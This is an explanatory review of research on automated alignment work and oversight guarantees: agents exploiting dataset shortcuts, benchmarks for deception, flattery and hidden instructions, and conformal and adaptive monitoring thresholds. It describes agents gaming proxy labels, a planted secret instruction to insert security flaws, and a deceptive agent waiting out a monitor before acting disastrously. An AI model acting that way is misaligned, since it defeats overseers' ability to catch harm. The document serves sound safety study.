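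More questions don't make up for having too few models. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six models to search for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, it cut the average error on those six models from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The nine Claude agents had tuned on only one pair of models, so their scores were weak evidence of how well a method would work on another pair.

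Organisers of Kaggle's data-analysis competitions were already rescoring the best entries on a fresh test set before AI agents took up such work. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the final scores often showed significant overfitting to the test set that competitors had used repeatedly.

### Shortcuts that an out-of-distribution test misses

A fresh test set corrects for luck but not for a misleading pattern found in both the old and new data. On the mathematics data, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On the code data, they worked out which programs came from the same language model and whether that model's programs tended to be right. Both patterns let them predict the labels without using the supervisor or judging the solution.

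Wen and colleagues had included an out-of-distribution test, in which the test data differ from the training data. They took the math test problems from another source, the AIME competition, and for code they trained on easy to medium problems and tested on harder ones. The shortcuts still worked, probably because they came from the way the researchers had assembled the solutions, and changing the problems did not affect that.

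If the most frequent answer is correct on 85% of both the training and the test problems, a method that always accepts it will pass the test. But an overseer who has only one proposed solution to each problem cannot use that method, because there are no answers to count. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes this as a gap between a proxy score and true quality that a held-out split cannot reveal, because the shortcut works on both splits.

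The researchers had tried to remove such patterns in advance. For example, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not predict the label. But they did not foresee the shortcuts the agents found, so they ran the main search on the chat data, which had proved harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and code for testing the finished methods.

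They recommend searching on several datasets from different fields and testing the result on new ones. For shortcuts like these, the new data should also be produced in a different way. For example, a team tuning debate could replace model-written solutions with students' work, so that a judge could no longer succeed by recognising a model's style.

### Ten alignment failures, several benchmarks each

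More carried over in a follow-up from August 2026, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and following instructions hidden in a document. Public benchmarks exist for all ten, so success was measurable.

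Three to five benchmarks, or parts of a single benchmark, measured each failure. On each one, the researchers the share of the gap to a perfect result that an agent's method closed, and the agent's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from them throughout.

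The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For each failure, the researchers then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gain held.

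As a final test, the researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke the misbehaviour and a judge model scores the result. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The researchers had not used Petri to choose these methods, so the selection process had not inflated the Petri scores.

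The number of benchmarks used in the search seems to have mattered. When a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark on hidden instructions, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means it did worse than the untrained model. But it closed 69.4% on the hidden benchmark, so anyone who checked only that benchmark would have approved a method that failed on the other two.

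These results show that the methods still helped after the move, but not that the winning method was still the best. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
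| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came between the lowest-ranked method and the middle one. On deception, the middle method did as well as the winner, within the margin of error. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) notes that once candidates are close to a strong baseline, the differences between them often fall within the noise. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell whether the gains stop beyond the middle method.

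Chen and colleagues also ran searches that accepted only methods a model judged to be novel. For flattery, the best method from this search closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% for the best from the ordinary search, but it did worse in Petri audits. For power seeking, the best methods from both searches closed 41% of the gap, but the novel one was much safer in the audits. A team choosing by benchmark scores would have picked the wrong method for flattery and had no basis for choosing one for power seeking.

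The check for side effects was also weak. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but with their sample sizes, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. All ten winners passed, even though their scores for following precise instructions all fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

Agents also tuned a production model directly. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri scores guided the search, so the result shows that a weaker model can tune a stronger one when a usable score exists. It is not evidence that a choice made on a smaller model carries over.

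### When success on a proxy supports trust on the real task

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues call tasks "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and "fuzzy" if the criteria are unclear. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Their concern is with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training an AI system on a proxy for such a task is justified, they argue, only if three claims hold:

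- Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the real task.
- This link still holds when the system moves from training to use.
- The performance itself also survives that move.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two claims because developers can keep training a system on data from its actual use. The same conditions apply to choosing a supervision method, but the proxy must also rank the methods correctly, since several may work on the real task and the team wants the best one.

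In the April experiment, success on chat did not reliably carry over to other tasks. Both methods that worked on chat also worked on mathematics, but only one worked on code. The Sonnet 4 trial changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it doesn't reveal which change stopped success from carrying over. Mathematics and code also had answer keys, so even the PGR of 0.94 shows only that the method carried over from one proxy to another.

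The August experiment supports the first claim more strongly, but only for failures that benchmarks can measure. The hidden benchmarks had to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, this mechanism was lying under pressure. The researchers treated lying on instruction as a different mechanism that might need a different fix. This is the right choice for testing whether a particular fix generalises, but it leaves open whether the fix would help against a kind of deception that no benchmark yet covers.

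Results from the larger models partly support the other two claims. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier system has. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and that Petri is only a proxy for misbehaviour in real use.

Chen and colleagues cite the argument of Bowkis and colleagues to defend their design, because it tests fixes on a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. That answers the concern for the agents' methods, but people still chose the benchmarks and decided what counts as deception. Judging whether those measurements are good enough evidence about a future system is the kind of fuzzy task Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

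One of the two ways they propose to validate a proxy is to become better at evaluating the real task, perhaps with a scalable oversight protocol. This is circular for a team that is still choosing that protocol, because the team would need a trustworthy protocol to check its choice.

The other way is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when success on a proxy will carry over. The Sonnet 4 trial is a small example, because a team could have predicted the result before training from the strength of the model's preferences. There is no similar explanation for why the best method's PGR fell to 0.47 on code, so a team could not predict its score on a fourth task.

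## Setting an oversight threshold with a statistical guarantee

A team that can't predict how well an oversight method will work on a new task can still try to limit harm by choosing how cautious the overseen system must be. Statistical methods can set this level of caution and guarantee that failures stay below a target rate. One method uses labelled cases collected before deployment. Another adjusts the level during deployment, which requires learning after each action whether that action did harm.

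### Calibrating on labelled cases

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe the first method, a form of conformal calibration. Suppose an overseer gives each output a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and a person takes over when the score reaches a cutoff. A failure is a bad output that gets through. The team labels n cases, counts the failures at each cutoff, and picks the least cautious cutoff that satisfies

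(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

This is the yes/no case of a general rule, n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ target, where B is the largest possible loss. An invented example with 199 cases and a 5% target:

| Person takes over at a score of | Failures among 199 cases | (failures + 1)/200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 8.5% |
| 6 | 12 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.0% |

The team would choose 5, since it can allow at most nine failures. With only 18 cases, even no failures would give 1/19, or 5.3%, so the team would have to use the most cautious setting and have a person check everything. Nineteen cases without a failure would be just enough, while a target of 0.1% would need at least 999 cases.

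The added failure stands for the next case, which is counted as a failure because nobody knows its label yet. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the 200, its chance of being one of the ten failures is 10/200.

The guarantee holds only if more caution never causes more failures. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the real failure rate can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. The guarantee limits failures as a share of all outputs, including those a person takes over. If a person takes over half of the outputs, a 5% failure rate means that 10% of the accepted outputs are bad.

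The 5% is also an average over all the sets of cases the team might have drawn. With 199 cases and finely graded scores, about one set in ten would produce a cutoff with a real failure rate above 7%. The team must choose the overseer before calibrating, because picking the best of several on the same cases would favor one that scored well partly by luck, as happens in automated searches.

### When the new cases differ

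The method's only assumption about the data is that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from one pool ensures this. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves the method but still assumes exchangeability.

Harder tasks break exchangeability because the next case is more likely to be a failure than a typical calibration case. A stronger system can break it even on the same tasks. Suppose 20% of a system's outputs are bad and the overseer catches three quarters of them, so the failure rate is 5%. If a stronger system produces as many bad outputs but makes them more convincing, and the overseer catches only half, the failure rate rises to 10%.

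*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that a threshold calibrated on easy questions for a 10% error rate gave a Qwen model an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones. Calibrating on hard questions was safe, but it made the system decline every easy question, although a threshold calibrated on easy questions would have let it answer them all with an error rate of 0.8%. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) warns that a change of task, prompts, model, verifier or labelling policy can make recalibration necessary.

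The guarantee weakens gradually as new cases diverge from the calibration cases. According to *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies language models' use of software tools, the expected failure rate is at most the target plus the total-variation distance between the two distributions of cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If a fifth of the new cases are of a kind absent from calibration, the distance is at least 0.2, so the bound for a 5% target rises to at least 25%. If the new cases have nothing in common with the calibration cases, the distance is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the failure rate.

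A team rarely knows this distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without knowing the two distributions' densities. A team can use unlabelled outputs from a frontier task to detect that the scores have changed, but not that outputs with the same score are now bad more often.

Two corrections help with milder changes. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives more weight to cases that should resemble the new one, such as recent cases when conditions drift slowly. Angelopoulos and colleagues reweight cases when only their mix changes. If hard cases make up 10% of calibration but 50% of use, each hard case gets a weight of 5 and each easy case a weight of 5/9. This reweighting requires some labelled hard cases, which a frontier task lacks. It also requires that similar cases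 are as likely to fail as before, which may not hold for a stronger system.

### Adjusting caution after every action

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the assumption of exchangeability by adjusting the caution during use. At each step, an AI agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. One is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers also score every action, and an action's penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for it and for the baseline. The protocol picks the action with the highest

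usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ is the level of caution. Suppose an action has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 2, and the baseline has a usefulness of 0.2. At λ = 0.2 the action wins, with 0.5 against 0.2. At λ = 0.4 it scores only 0.1, so the agent falls back on the baseline.

After each action, the protocol learns the loss (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and adds η × (loss − target) to λ, where η sets the step size. With a 5% target and η at 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so one failure cancels out 19 safe actions. If failures are more frequent than one in 20, λ keeps rising until the agent always takes the baseline, which by assumption does no harm. Starting from λ = 0, the failure rate after T actions is therefore at most

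target + (λ* / η + 1) / T,

where λ* is the level at which the baseline always wins. The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, even one chosen by an adversary.

How soon the guarantee becomes useful depends on the overseers. Suppose every action is at most 1 point more useful than the baseline. If every action other than the baseline has a penalty of at least 0.5, λ* is at most 2, and after 300 actions the bound is 2.6 points above the target. If the smallest penalty is 0.01, λ* could be 100, and reaching the same bound could take about 13,000 actions. A stronger system that hides harm better could therefore cause many more failures before the guarantee becomes useful.

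Overman and Bayati tested the protocol on 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, each with a different amount of effort. The low-effort patch was the baseline. Half the time, the prompt for the high-effort patch included a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each patch in ten separate calls, with only four random files from the project for context in each call.

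The last column below, calculated from the published results, shows the share of issues that would be solved by choosing at random between the high-effort patch and the baseline. The odds are set so that the rate of flawed patches matches the protocol's.

| Target | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved | Issues solved by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
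| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The protocol came close to its targets, but solved only about one to four more of the 300 issues than the lottery would have. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and a 5% target, the failure rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten. The protocol got this close mainly because it received feedback after each issue on whether it had accepted a flawed patch. Poor overseers can also meet a target if the agent falls back on the baseline often enough, so a team comparing protocols would have to compare how much useful work each allows at the same failure rate. Here that comparison required hidden software tests, which a frontier task doesn't have.

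The protocol adapted well when the share of issues with secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80%. It accepted flawed patches on 6.1% of issues, against a target of 5%, while a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold accepted them on 18.2%.

However, adjusting the threshold as data arrives can't make an infeasible error target useful. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested another adaptive method. When data drifted over time, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one missed in one. When the researchers switched to different datasets, where average error rates were 40% to 84%, both missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. In the runs that met the target, the system declined to answer almost everything.

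### Feedback that misses harm

In the software experiment, the feedback was perfect because the experimenters knew which patches had the secret instruction. Overman and Bayati also used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and separate calls to the same model labelled ethical violations. With a 10% target, the violation rates in two games were 10.9% and 8.2%. These rates count only the violations that Sonnet labelled, and the player and labeller could have missed the same ones because they were the same model.

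Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the feedback average out over time, but systematic errors may not. If the feedback misses 40% of failures, the protocol can settle at an observed failure rate of 5% while the true rate is 8.3%. If it misses 90%, the true rate can reach 50%. On a frontier task, nobody can measure how many failures the feedback misses.

Late feedback is less of a problem. A delay of up to D actions adds at most D/T to the bound, so a delay of 30 adds at most 10 percentage points after 300 actions and 1 percentage point after 3,000. However, the guarantee limits the average rate of failures, not the damage from any one of them. A deceptive agent could behave well until λ fell to zero, then do something disastrous. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring individual actions.

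### Guarantees from small checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a guarantee that needs neither labelled cases nor feedback on whether past answers were right. A person reviews one claim by asking the AI system for details and checking them. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

The guarantee against accepting false claims uses two rates for each round. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. A check is sure to have some chance of exposing a false claim only if the person does it correctly, so the claim passes with probability at most

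1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying these probabilities over the rounds gives the highest chance of accepting a false claim. A third rate, a, is the lowest chance that the AI system answers adequately when the claim is true. A true claim passes each round with probability at least a × c.

One of the paper's examples checks a claimed product of two matrices by multiplying both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so q is 0.5. The table uses this q and a = 99%.

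| Checks | False claim accepted, c = 99% | True claim accepted, c = 99% | False claim accepted, c = 90% | True claim accepted, c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | at most 6.5% | at least 92.3% | at most 9.2% | at least 63.0% |
| 5 | at most 3.3% | at least 90.4% | at most 5.0% | at least 56.2% |
| 6 | at most 1.7% | at least 88.6% | at most 2.8% | at least 50.0% |

Suppose the team wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Five checks meet both targets if the person is 99% reliable. If the person is only 90% reliable, no number of checks meets both, because each check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

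Small checks can also reveal too little. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. If the schedule breaks only one, a check of a single requirement chosen at random has a 1% chance of covering it. A person who is right 90% of the time would need 332 checks to accept at most 5% of false claims, and the guaranteed chance of a true claim passing them all would be close to zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

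### Measuring the rates on small steps

In these examples, q follows from how the team chooses the checks, so nobody has to measure it. For this to work, the team needs a list of requirements complete enough that every false claim violates at least one of them. Such a list exists for a schedule but not for a claim that an AI system is safe to deploy.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) also derives an error bound from random sampling. It considers a long computation that uses many human judgements and whose result stays the same if a small share of them change. A false result then requires more than that share to be wrong. If the share is 5%, a random sample of 59 judgements would include no wrong ones less than 5% of the time. The verifier also resets the AI system between questions, so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier ones. But the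 proof treats human judgements as correct by definition, so the bound doesn't cover cases where people are systematically wrong.

A team could estimate c by giving people small steps with known answers, even when nobody can check the whole claim. If a reviewer made no mistakes on 299 randomly chosen steps, the team could be 95% confident that the reviewer's average error rate on such steps was below 1%. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate does not establish c, which must hold in every round and however the AI system presents its answers. Suppose people are 100% reliable on 98% of steps and 50% reliable on the rest. Their average is 99%, but a deceptive system might steer every check to the difficult steps. Five matrix checks could then let through up to 23.7% of false claims, instead of the 3.3% expected if people were 99% reliable on every step.

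Zhang and colleagues have not measured c or a with people, but they ran simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the prescribed checks. On GPQA, Haiku accepted without change 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. These figures do not measure q or c, but a team that used Haiku's false-acceptance rate on GPQA to predict its rate on the harder test would have predicted less than half the actual rate.
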